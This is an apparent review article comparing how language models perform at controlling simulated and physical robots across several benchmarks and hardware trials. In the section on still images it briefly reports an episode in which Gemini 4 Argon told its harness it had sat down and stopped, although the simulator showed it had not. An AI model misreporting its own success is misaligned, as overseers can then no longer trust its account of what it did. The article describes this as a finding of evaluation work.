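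Good subgoals did not help a controller that couldn't carry them out. GPT-6 Astra helped only when it could change or reject a movement before the arm made it. Reviewing four movements at once was much cheaper than reviewing each one and worked at least as well. GPT-6 Astra alone scored 15.6%, well below the 22.48% that Zhang and colleagues reported for the same model on RoboDojo. The two studies used different harnesses, and the SenseTime-led team averaged over task groups, so both figures depend on the study's method as well as the model.

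The command format also affected success. Requiring the model to send joint angles lowered its success rate from 15.6% to 9.7%, while letting it send a direction and a distance raised the rate to 18.1%. The rate fell to 11.4% when the model always sent four movements at a time, and rose to 20.0% when it could choose between one and four. Choosing the number lets the model move quickly through open space and look more often near the object.

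Some failures remained even with demonstrations and ten times the steps. In one RoboDojo task, GPT-6 Astra had to hang mugs on pegs. It treated the overlap between a mug's handle and a peg in the camera image as proof that the mug was hanging. It never checked whether the peg went through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. In another episode, it put away a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on their stand, but then went back to adjust one earcup, pulled the headphones off and ran out of steps before hanging them again.

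Extra steps don't help after an irreversible mistake. In a pouring task, the cup tipped over early and the liquid spilled. The model set the cup upright and resumed pouring, but it could not recover the spilled liquid, and the episode failed with most of the allowed steps unused.

### RoboColiseum: strong understanding, weaker handling

RoboColiseum's first season has four tracks. Instruction following tests whether the robot picks the right object from a description, for example by colour, number or purpose. Spatial reasoning covers tasks such as placing an object to the left of another or ordering blocks by size. General manipulation includes opening a door, pouring, scooping popcorn and lifting a pot with both hands. The robustness track repeats the instruction-following tasks with changes to the lighting, camera, image quality, wording or starting position.

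Huang and colleagues tested four general models with the Agent2Act loop and gave them no task-specific advice. The table also includes Prime-0, the trained policy with the highest overall score.

| System | Instruction following | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime-0 (trained policy) | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 | 76.3 |
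| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 66.9 |

These scores give partial credit for each stage of a task, so they are not success rates. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are tied, because their overall scores differ by 0.3 points and each model attempted each case only once. Gemini 4 Argon ran at a lower reasoning setting than the others because its responses were too slow at the higher one.

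Prime-0 and the two best general models had similar overall scores. Both general models did better at understanding instructions and spatial relations, but they trailed Prime-0 by about 20 points in general manipulation. Prime-0 appears on the October leaderboard as "Paimon", with identical scores.

Not every trained policy has this advantage. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the platform's own report, lists 12 trained policies with general manipulation scores from 34.7 to 66.1. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 46.7 would put it level with the weaker half of that list, just below LingBot-VLA 2.0 (47.0) and above GR00T N1.7 (43.8).

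Scores also varied widely between tasks on the same track. All four general models scored between 0.68 and 0.86 out of 1 on opening a door, but none scored above 0.07 on sorting a continuous stream of objects. On the spatial track, GPT-6.1 Sol stacked blocks perfectly, but all four models scored zero on stacking bowls because they kept failing to grip the rim until they ran out of steps.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the general manipulation failures to a poor understanding of how to handle particular objects. When they told GPT-6 Astra how to hold the pot, it lined up both grippers with the handles and held the pot more steadily, so the arms were already capable of the grasp. This is only one case, and advice may help less with a task such as pouring, where the robot has to control the motion continuously.

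Every model's score dropped most when the researchers degraded the images by removing random frames, covering part of the lens or adding noise. GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 96 to 18 points, GPT-6 Astra from 99 to 68, Gemini 4 Argon from 86 to 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 from 97 to 76. Greasy lenses are common in kitchens, so a drop like Sol's would matter more to an owner than a few points' difference in the normal score. Even rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered the models' scores by 9 to 18 points.

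Yin and colleagues also compared simulated and real scores for 22 combinations of robot and task. The correlation was 0.97, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line. A correlation this high makes the simulator useful for predicting which combinations will work better on real hardware. But the correlation would be the same if every simulated score were 20 points too high, and it covers only those 22 combinations.

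### A humanoid that learns from practice

In November, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Robotics-Sim in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Unlike a table-top arm, the robot in this test has to walk and choose where to stand. Each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models work in coding harnesses, so they can write and run programs to move the robot.

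For each task, the model gets five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene. It then keeps only the files it wrote, which can contain notes, code and reusable skills. The ten scored episodes take place in new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. Each scored episode starts with a fresh copy of the practice files, so the model can't carry lessons from one scored episode to the next.

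| Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the given melody |
| Chess | The board shows the checkmate, and the hand is open |
| Abacus | The abacus shows the correct sum |
| Box to shelf | The box rests on the right shelf, with the hands away |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack, with the hands away |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum |
| Conveyor | The part sits fully in place on a moving cart's fitting, and the hand is open |
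| Pour-over coffee | At least 150 ml goes through the dripper and at most 5% spills |
| Watering plants | Every pot gets at least 60 ml and at most 20% spills |
| Walking | The robot reaches the goal without moving a package |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score, 71.0, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. These scores include partial credit. Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Fable 5.2 and 41 for Sol, and averaged about 26 points in the other 39.

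GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate varied widely by task. It succeeded in all ten episodes each of walking, the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor, but in none of the laundry episodes. On the other five tasks combined, it succeeded in 21 of 50 episodes.

Every model reached the goal in every walking episode. In July, Anthropic had reported that frontier models could not control humanoid robots without a pretrained policy. The difference may reflect rapid progress, or the models may have had a different task, since walking is much easier if other software keeps the robot balanced.

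Nearly all the models failed at the dishwasher and laundry tasks. Only five of 90 dishwasher episodes ended with the dish in the rack. No laundry episode ended with even one item in the washing machine, so relaxing the requirement to load every piece would not have produced any successes. Five practice episodes can help a model refine a technique that partly works, but they may be of little use when it has no success to learn from.

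Artificial Analysis also has a bonus task called "fragile dishwasher", separate from the ten scored tasks. The success rule for the ordinary dishwasher task covers only the position of the dish and the hands, so a robot could pass with a chipped plate. A test with fragile dishes could in principle distinguish careful from careless loading.

The practice files make this test more realistic in one respect than the SenseTime-led study's LIBERO trials, because a new owner could let a robot practise but would rarely have successful demonstrations recorded on the same model of robot. In a real kitchen, however, the owner would have to clean up after each of the five practice runs.

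### What a nearly solved test shows

A score above 95% is good evidence that a model can do those tasks under the test's conditions. GPT-6 Astra's LIBERO-Pro score is stronger evidence than a score on the original LIBERO would be, because LIBERO-Pro deliberately changes the scenes. But when several systems score that high, there are too few failures to rank them well.

High scores are also a poor guide to performance on new tasks. RoboLab, another table-top benchmark in the SenseTime-led study, comes with no training demonstrations. GPT-6 Astra did better there than the other systems tested, but its success rate was only moderate even with the larger step budget. Demonstrations helped most where the test tasks closely resembled them.

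RoboColiseum's second season shows that good scores can drop sharply when the tasks change. Its tracks cover precise insertion, the same tasks on four different robots, whole-body movement and multi-fingered hands.

| System | Precision | Four robots | Whole body | Dexterous hands | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33.0 | 18.0 | 18.4 | 3.7 | 18.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.6 | 12.4 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
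| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.2 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 4.7 | 11.8 |
| π0.5 (trained policy) | 4.2 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 16.8 | 11.2 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 76.0 in the first season and 13.7 in the second. It scored zero for dexterous hands, which is consistent with an earlier trial by Huang and colleagues, in which it had to set 20 finger-joint angles per hand and never got a stable grip on a bowl.

Part of the drop may come from stricter scoring. For trained policies, Yin and colleagues give the second-season formula as:

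episode score = (100 × progress + 25 × completion) / 125

Progress is the weighted share of stages completed, and completion is 1 only if the policy finishes every stage within its action budget. A stage finished within the budget earns full credit, which then falls steadily to zero at 1.5 times the budget. A policy that finishes every stage but uses 1.25 times the budget on each one gets half the progress credit and no completion bonus, or 40 points out of 100. General models have separate limits on how often they can be called, so the table isn't a controlled comparison between them and π0.5.

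Robots' Last Exam, another new test, opened to the public on 28 November 2026 with ten workplace scenes, including making milk tea, making coffee and working as a cashier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero in manipulation, according to the headline of *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina Tech (新浪科技). The article calls the scenes "real" workplaces, which could mean physical sites or simulations of actual jobs, so it is unclear whether the zeros are simulated or physical results.

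Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and reports the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% by November.

The SenseTime-led team's prototype household test removes two advantages of simulators that harder tasks alone would not. Its simulated apartment comes with no demonstrations and keeps running while the model thinks. In one episode, GPT-6 Astra had to take bacon from a refrigerator. It held the door open with one arm, but the door blocked its other arm. When it let go to reach inside, the door swung shut. Moving the robot's base would have solved the problem, but the model kept planning for the gripper and the handle.

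In another episode, it watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds, but the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after the egg was done, and the egg charred. An ordinary success test might have missed this. In BEHAVIOR-1K, a widely used household benchmark, food that has passed a certain temperature counts as cooked even if it later burns.

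## Tests that isolate one skill at a time

If a robot fails to put an apple in a sink, the attempt counts as zero in the success rate, whatever the cause. The model may have failed to recognize the sink, misjudged where it was, skipped a step, or planned well but let go of the apple too early. Yang and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's EmbodiedBench errors by type afterward, but an episode record often fits more than one explanation. An early mistake also hides later weaknesses, because an agent that never finds the sink is never tested on putting the apple in.

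Diagnostic tests are meant to separate the abilities in advance. Designers may ask the model a question about each step, shrink the task until it needs only one skill, or supply a skill themselves and see whether the success rate rises.

### Questions about each step

*BEAR* (Qi, Zhao et al., 2025) divides household tasks into 14 skills and tests them with 4,469 questions about images and videos. The skills fall into five groups: pointing at an object, drawing a box around it, judging how a hand, gripper or object should move, reasoning about space, and following a plan. A sixth group combines the skills in 35 simulated episodes. For "put the apple in the sink", the model has to choose the next action, locate the sink, pick a path to it, work out which side it is on, mark it in the image and predict the movement that puts the apple inside. An episode counts as a success only if every answer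 is correct.

The best of 20 models, GPT-5, averaged 52%, and most scored between 20% and 40%. Five volunteers averaged 89% on a smaller set of the same questions. These averages include partial credit because the box questions are scored by overlap, which is the area that the model's box and the correct box share, divided by the area they cover together. GPT-5 scored 0.33 to 0.41 on overlap, and the volunteers scored about 0.8.

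Qi and colleagues then examined GPT-4o's errors and attributed 54.8% to perception, 22.4% to reasoning and the rest to a mixture. In one spatial question, a model gave the wrong direction because it mistook a poster for the journal it had been asked about. Someone who saw only the answer might have blamed the model's spatial reasoning.

The 54.8% figure depends partly on the mix of questions. Six of the 14 skills consist of marking something in an image, so most errors on them are bound to be perceptual. But perception errors also outnumbered reasoning errors on the spatial and planning questions. This is better evidence that some apparent reasoning failures start with a misread image.

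### Supplying a skill for free

If poor perception is the main problem, an agent should do much better once it has a correct description of the scene. Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* with NativeEmbodied, a benchmark of 1,085 samples in the household simulator AI2-THOR. It has three full tasks: searching for an object, moving an object to a given place, and exploring a room to answer a question. In one example, an agent was asked how many ladles were in a room that had two, but it stopped exploring too soon and gave the wrong number.

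The benchmark also has four skill tests in the same simulator:

- **Perception:** list the visible objects, where they are and what they are on or in.
- **Alignment:** turn the camera until an object already in view is at the centre.
- **Navigation:** get within 1 m of an object that is visible from across the room.
- **Planning:** carry out a household task with ready-made commands for getting around.

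Peng and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. Perception scores ranged only from 67 to 84, but the other scores varied widely. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Alignment | Navigation | Planning | Full task: search | Full task: move an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 72.5 | 34.6 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.1 | 41.7 | 68.4 | 14.4 | 33.7 |
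| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.4 | 27.8 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 50.0 | 58.6 | 0.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 12.7 | 61.1 | 37.8 | 2.0 | 8.3 |

The researchers then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet one skill at a time. An accurate text description of each image made little difference to its performance on any full task. A command that aimed the camera at a visible object helped a lot with searching. Teleporting to visible objects and receiving a ready-made list of subtasks each helped with exploration and with moving objects.

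The apparent contradiction with BEAR may arise because the two studies define perception differently. For Peng and colleagues, it means naming objects and saying roughly where they are. Qi and colleagues also include pointing to an exact place in the image, which is close to what the alignment test requires. Both results could hold if these models were much better at identifying what was in a picture than at locating it exactly. Each diagnosis relies on a single 2024 model, so neither is strong evidence about current models. Navigation in particular has improved. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, the best agent completed 88% of routes through whole buildings when it had mapping tools.

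### Finding the exact spot

*EPIC-Bench* (Shan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 80 models on finding exact places in images. The benchmark has 6,661 samples, each with one or more images, an instruction and a hand-checked outline of the correct area. Its 23 tasks include finding described objects, marking floor a robot can cross and marking the part of a tool to hold. Most scores depend on how well the model's area overlaps the correct one, and some also depend on whether the model found the right number of objects.

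Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 54.8, followed by Qwen3-VL-235B with 50.9 and GPT-5.5 with 50.2. Scores were much lower for marking the part of an object that a task requires: 30.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, 24.6 for GPT-5.5 and 9.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models tended to mark the whole object instead. They also counted poorly when the correct number of targets was zero or more than one. A robot with this weakness might pick up an intact glass when asked to remove broken ones, even if none are broken.

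Shan and colleagues tested whether such errors matter for a simulated arm. The model marked the target, and a ready-made program worked out the grasp. Some instructions named the object ("cookie box"), while others described it indirectly ("the red object pointed to by the scissors").

| Gemini 3, 100 trials per row | Found the target | Grasped it | Grasped it when given the correct outline |
|---|---|---|---|
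| Named object | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| Indirect description | 45.5% | 44% | 90% |

The arm could grasp the objects equally well in both conditions, so the drop came from the model marking the wrong place. Skill and success were closely linked partly because the model's only task was to find the target. A model that controls the arm directly can fail in many other ways.

### Planning questions that need no pictures

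*RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the process, with 6,092 questions about understanding instructions, perception, planning, affordances and failures. An affordance is a possibility for action, such as where to grip an apple, how a drawer can move or where a robot should stand to reach a microwave. Much of the material comes from recordings of real robots. Some instructions are indirect, such as "I'm thirsty" instead of "Retrieve a drink".

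Long plans are hard to score because the same steps can often go in several orders. For each task, annotators drew a graph showing which steps must come before others. A language model compares the proposed steps with this reference, then works through the plan to check whether it would achieve the required changes, such as an open drawer. Each of these two checks is worth up to 10 points, and the total is divided by 20. These scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human judgments, compared with 0.73 for an older method.

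The current version includes 18 models, some from 2026. The table compares the best of them with people and with GPT-5.4 when it received no images.

| Area | Best model | People | GPT-5.4 without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 67.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 74.3 | 27.1 |
| Affordances | 85.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 82.6 | 25.6 |
| Long plans | 79.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 54.5 | 73.7 |
| Identifying planning mistakes | 80.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 80.7 | 32.6 |
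| Identifying execution mistakes | 43.7 (RoboBrain-2.5-4B) | 47.3 | 11.9 |

Without images, GPT-5.4 outscored people on long plans and did slightly better than it did with images (70.9). A high planning score on RoboBench is therefore weak evidence that a model can plan for the room in front of it. Images mattered more when the instruction was indirect, with GPT-5.4 scoring 50.8 with them and 38.5 without. This makes sense because a model needs to know which drinks are there to choose one for a thirsty person.

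Execution mistakes were the hardest to identify. For example, a model might have to tell whether a gripper was in the wrong place or at the wrong angle. Most models scored between 15% and 27%, and people scored below 50%, so the images may often show too little to identify the mistake. An agent that can't tell why a grasp failed will have trouble correcting it.

### When the scene gives away the task

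A robot can also succeed without using its instruction. Suppose the only task in a training scene with a bowl and a plate is "put the bowl on the plate". A policy that ignores the instruction can succeed every time. Another scene has two cups and two shelves, and the robot may have to put either cup on either shelf. If these four tasks are equally common, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed only a quarter of the time.

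Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this redundancy with what they call scene entropy. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, the formula is:

*H* = Σ (*K*ₛ/*K*) log₂ *K*ₛ

Here *K*ₛ is the number of tasks that share starting scene *s*, and *K* is the total number of tasks. The two scenes above give (1/5) × log₂ 1 + (4/5) × log₂ 4 = 1.6 bits. A value of zero means the scene always determines the task. Four standard LIBERO task sets have a value of 0.88 bits, equivalent to fewer than two equally likely tasks per scene. RoboFollow has a value of 3.78 bits, equivalent to about 14 per scene.

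RoboFollow has 75 training tasks with 50 demonstrations each. In its spatial scene, several objects look alike, and the instruction identifies the target by its position, for example to the left of another object. Guo and colleagues trained nine robot policies on the demonstrations and then changed the positions of the objects, the instructions or both. New instructions recombined words and actions from training, so they did not require new movements. An "intent score" measures whether the robot goes for the right target, even if it then fails to grasp it.

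| Intent score (%) | π0.5, spatial scene | π0, spatial scene | π0.5, colour, size and shape | π0, colour, size and shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 99.1 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 95.6 |
| Objects swapped | 45.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| New instructions | 58.0 | 4.1 | 32.4 | 36.3 |
| Both changed | 44.9 | 15.7 | 34.2 | 35.2 |

π0 is the predecessor of π0.5. After objects in the spatial scene changed places, π0 never went for the right one. Clumsiness can't explain this, because the intent score doesn't require a successful grasp.

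The policies did use the instruction in some way. With a blank instruction, π0.5 completed only 6.3% of the spatial tasks under training conditions, down from 98.8%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the policies treat an instruction as a label for a memorized behaviour without understanding its parts. The results fit that conclusion, which would also explain why doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised scores without closing the gap. Using five wordings per instruction instead of one helped more when both the scene and the instruction changed, raising π0.5's intent score from 41.5% to 53.0%.

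In a small trial on a physical robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions it had seen in training and 6 of 40 with new ones. The two sets had different mixes of picking and stacking tasks, so some of the new tasks may have been harder.

RoboFollow did not test general models that control a robot without task-specific training. These models may not share this weakness, since GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on RoboColiseum's instruction-following track.

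### Whether skill scores predict task success

NativeEmbodied tested the same 15 models on the individual skills and the full tasks, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. In the published scores, searching has a correlation of 0.82 with alignment but only 0.39 with navigation. This fits the experiment in which help with aiming the camera made searching much easier.

The correlation between planning and moving objects is even higher, at 0.93, but it falls to 0.58 among the 11 proprietary models. Much of the overall correlation comes from the four open-weight models, which did badly on both skills. A correlation across models of very different strength may mostly show that stronger models are better at everything.

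The best comparison for late 2026 is the Embodied Agent Arena, in which Huang and colleagues compared ten models on tasks from 32 sources. The table shows seven of the models. "Usable part" is the overlap between the area a model outlined and the part of the object needed for the action.

| Model | Spatial questions | Usable part (0 to 1) | Planning tasks | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
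| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 0.44 | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 0.38 | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 0.31 | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 0.40 | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.4% | 0.29 | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.6% | 0.25 | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-27B | 48.0% | 0.05 | 19.1% | 11.0% |

Across all ten models, spatial scores correlate at 0.80 with planning and 0.63 with manipulation. Scores for outlining the usable part correlate somewhat more strongly with manipulation, at 0.78. With so few models, these figures are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.63 correlation runs from about 0 to 0.9.

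Individual models can differ greatly from the trend. Qwen-Max answered spatial questions about as well as GPT-6 Astra but completed less than a quarter as many manipulation tasks. Coding errors unrelated to spatial skill may explain part of this gap. In CALVIN, a test in which a simulated arm tries to complete five tasks in a row, Qwen-Max wrote code with syntax errors in 95 of 200 rounds.

Skill scores can also combine different kinds of failure. Gemini 4 Argon scored 30% on four hard questions about directions in a video, each asked five times. It answered correctly in six of the 20 runs and incorrectly in four, and in the other ten it used up its token budget without answering.

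Luo and colleagues trained eight small open-weight models on robot demonstrations and compared the success of the resulting policies with the models' RoboBench scores. Scores on questions about objects had a correlation of 0.88 with success on CALVIN but only 0.01 with success on LIBERO's long tasks. For affordance questions, the correlations were 0.05 on CALVIN and 0.68 on LIBERO's long tasks.

The data is too thin to support Luo and colleagues' suggestion that the two tests depend on different abilities. Of the eight models, the two from the PaliGemma family scored far lower than the six Qwen models on the object questions and lower on CALVIN. Among the Qwen models alone, the correlation is slightly negative (−0.23). The affordance scores ranged from 17% to 28%, close to GPT-5.4's score without the images, so luck may explain many of the differences between models.

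An experiment that changes a skill is better evidence than a correlation. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models on several sets of questions about robots and space before turning them into robot policies. One set raised the model's score on similar questions by 60%. None of the extra training improved control on CALVIN, and most of it made control slightly worse. Training the visual part of a related model to predict robot movements did help, so the visual skills useful for control may differ from those the question sets measure.

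RoboFollow also shows that a model that answers questions about a scene well does not necessarily make a good robot policy. The model inside π0.5 answered only 3 of 20 questions about the colours, identities and positions of objects in one scene, while Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19. Yet when Guo and colleagues built a policy around the Qwen model, its intent score fell to 6.3% after the objects swapped places, compared with 75.7% for π0.5. The two policies also generated movements differently, so the comparison doesn't rule out that better question answering helps.

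### Adding visual tools

Qi and colleagues used their diagnosis to build BEAR-Agent, which lets a model call tools that find objects, estimate depth, draw the path of a movement and keep a record of the scene. BEAR-Agent raised GPT-5's average score on BEAR by 9.12 points. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, adding the tools to an existing system that chose grasp points raised the success rate by about 20 points on average. In 30 trials with a physical arm, the gain over InternVL3-8B was about 23 points, or roughly seven more successes.

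These gains suggest that better visual information improves action, at least when the model mainly has to choose a point. But the experiments don't show which tool was responsible, and BEAR-Agent supplied some knowledge about movement as well as visual information.

Simple marks on the image can help too. On EPIC-Bench, highlighting the objects mentioned in the instruction helped the models find the right area. Stronger reasoning models gained more from an exact outline than from a plain box, while weaker ones gained more from the box. On a physical robot, another program or a person would have to supply those marks.

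### What still images leave out

A model that answers a question about a still image doesn't change anything in the scene, and few researchers check whether performance on such fixed inputs carries over to action. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) surveys 160 benchmarks for embodied AI and finds 43 that score predictions or generated output without running the environment. Only four connect such scores to success in a running environment.

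In a running environment, the model has to notice and repair the effects of its own mistakes. *VABench* covers 14 task families in which general models choose camera views and send exact movement commands. The models located targets well but were weak at correcting themselves during an episode, and the best one completed 53.9% of the tasks on average.

Huang and colleagues describe an episode in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to pick up a ball and put it in a bin. The model brought the gripper to within 2.8 mm of its intended position above the ball. But four later checks all showed that the gripper was empty, and the ball had moved from its starting place. A question about the ball's position in the first image would not have revealed the problem.

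The same study includes eight tasks in which a simulated humanoid has to sit down, and none of the ten models completed any of them. In one episode, Gemini 4 Argon found the couch, gave the command to sit, reported that it was seated and stopped, but according to the simulator's check it was not seated.

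## Trials on physical robots

A 2026 navigation survey by Wang and colleagues includes trials on a physical robot in ten real scenes. One system, which uses a single network to turn the instruction and colour images directly into movements, succeeded in 61% of episodes in simulation but only 22% on the robot. A two-layer system, in which the upper layer picks a waypoint and the lower layer steers the robot there, reached 51% on the robot.

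Layering plausibly helps because a real robot doesn't move exactly as commanded. A lower layer that measures the robot's motion can correct much of the error before the upper layer chooses its next action, while a single network has to detect the error from later images. These errors can be large. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, the four-legged robot turned much less than its agent had commanded.

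However, the trials compared two different systems, not one system with and without layers, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Even 51% is far below the results in idealized simulations, where the best navigation systems exceed 85%. Wang and colleagues also found that current methods avoid obstacles poorly and are very sensitive to the type of instruction.

Simulators look more trustworthy for manipulation. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, simulated scores closely tracked real ones. But *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the SenseTime-led report, notes that researchers have shown such agreement only for short table-top tasks, not for long household activities.

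### What hardware adds

**Contact forces.** A robot arm controlled to hold a position behaves roughly like a spring. If the target position is a distance Δ*x* inside a solid object, the arm pushes on the object with a force of about *F* = *k*Δ*x*, where *k* is the arm's stiffness. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a target 5 mm below a table's surface produces 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. Many robots stop automatically when the force gets too high. In the SenseTime-led trials, a Franka arm stopped this way when its gripper touched the table while folding thin cloth, and such stops usually ended the trial.

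To reach a cup in a camera image, a robot needs the camera's exact position and angle relative to the arm. If the recorded angle is off by one degree, a point 60 cm away will appear about 1 cm from its true position. This calibration error hardly matters for a bowl, but it is too large for a plug. A simulator can supply the position and angle exactly, but the owner of a real robot has to measure them. *Getting out of the way* (Bercik, 2026) describes setting up a $415 hobby arm with GPT-6 Astra's help, using printed markers on the table and the arm's joints so that the camera could locate them.

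**Wear and overheating.** Bercik also spent a lot of time on software that cuts the power when a motor is overloaded. In the SenseTime-led trials, GPT-6 Astra had no direct information about the load that its commands placed on the motors. During repeated grasp attempts, the finger joints of one robot hand stalled. The model interrupted the attempt when the hand reached 62 °C, the limit it had set for itself. On another robot, an overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers.

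Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time before its next movement, and in a real room the surroundings can change during the pause. Some kinds of control leave no time for pauses. In one attempt to have the model directly control a four-legged robot's walking, it had to supply 50 commands a second. The attempt ended after five seconds because the model could not keep up.

**Resets and judging.** After each physical episode, someone has to put everything back and, usually, judge the result. According to the SenseTime-led report, programs that judge success from images reach at most 60% balanced accuracy on contact-heavy assembly tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing would score 50%.

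All of this limits how many times researchers can repeat a trial. If each attempt takes an hour, one robot can make eight in a working day, so 100 attempts at one task take more than two weeks. Many results from physical robots therefore come from fewer than 20 attempts.

### A block in a bowl and a piece in a puzzle

In September 2026, Robocurve, a public benefit corporation that measures how well AI models and robots do real-world tasks, had GPT-6 Astra try two tasks with a robot arm, 20 times each. The model put a red block in a bowl 19 times but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess only twice. The results appear in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced).

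Twenty attempts are enough to show that the second task is much harder. The 95% confidence interval for the puzzle piece is about 3% to 30%, while the interval for the block starts at 76%.

The bowl tolerates an error of several centimetres, while the puzzle piece has to line up closely with its recess. The gripper may also hide the recess during the final alignment, when seeing it matters most. 机器之心 attributes the failures to weak control of fine contact and force. In this kind of setup, the model sends positions for the gripper and ordinary software works out the joint angles. A person would slide the piece around gently until it dropped in, but that is hard to do with position commands and a pause before each one.

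*GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that a run cost $0.94 with GPT-6 Astra and $2.12 with Claude Fable 5.1, and that both models failed at fine precision. GPT-6 Astra needs ten attempts on average to place a puzzle piece correctly, so each correctly placed piece costs about $9.40 if a puzzle attempt costs the same as a block attempt.

Repeated trials like these are much more informative than the videos that made GPT-6 Astra famous among roboticists. In the best-known video, the model used a cheap arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, though Williams notes that the good result came after five iterations. In another demonstration, a researcher gave the model a video of a person doing a new task, and the robot did it on the first try. One success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 21% to 100%.

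### GPT-6 Astra on eight robots

The SenseTime-led team tried GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of hardware: three single arms, a pair of arms with grippers, a pair with many-fingered hands, two wheeled robots with arms, and a Unitree G1 humanoid. The team had given the model demonstrations in its simulated tests but gave it none here. Instead, a person wrote notes about each robot, including its joint limits, camera positions and forbidden actions. For some robots, the notes also included advice on the task, such as where to grip an object. The model had no ready-made commands like "pick" or "insert".

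Each trial normally had a 60-minute limit instead of a step limit. An operator held an emergency stop throughout, and a person judged success from the physical result, not from the model's own report.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Turning, approaching a target and stopping (humanoid) | 3 of 3 |
| Picking up an object and dropping it in place (humanoid) | 2 of 3 |
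| Folding cloth (Franka arm) | 2 of 4 |
| Navigation and search (wheeled robot) | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |

These results match Robocurve's quite well. The model reliably moved solid objects to places with some room for error, but it failed when parts had to fit together. Eleven failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 25%, which would still be too low for a household robot that has to plug in a lamp.

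Some of the plug failures reflect the robots' limits as well as the model's. On one arm, two of the three trials ended when a joint's collision protection shut the robot down, which the model could not recover from. Because a clumsy attempt can end a physical trial, the model often can't use the extra steps that helped it so much in simulation.

Notes written by an expert can partly replace the demonstrations that the model had in simulation. On the robot with many-fingered hands, GPT-6 Astra failed all three grasps when it had to work out the finger positions itself. With grasp scripts a person had written, it picked up a toy in all three attempts. On one of the wheeled robots, the model wrote its own notes without moving the robot, using the manufacturer's documentation and checks of the sensors and controllers. That approach would save an expert's time, though the team did not measure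 how much the notes helped.

Giving a model predefined movements doesn't always improve its performance. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed Trossen robot. When the model chose from predefined movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at the simpler of two tests. When it controlled the arms directly from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder test, which involved selecting the right object.

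The two findings are compatible. The grasp scripts coordinated the many finger joints, which GPT-6 Astra does badly, and still let the model look and adjust. Toropov's predefined movements probably limited its ability to do so.

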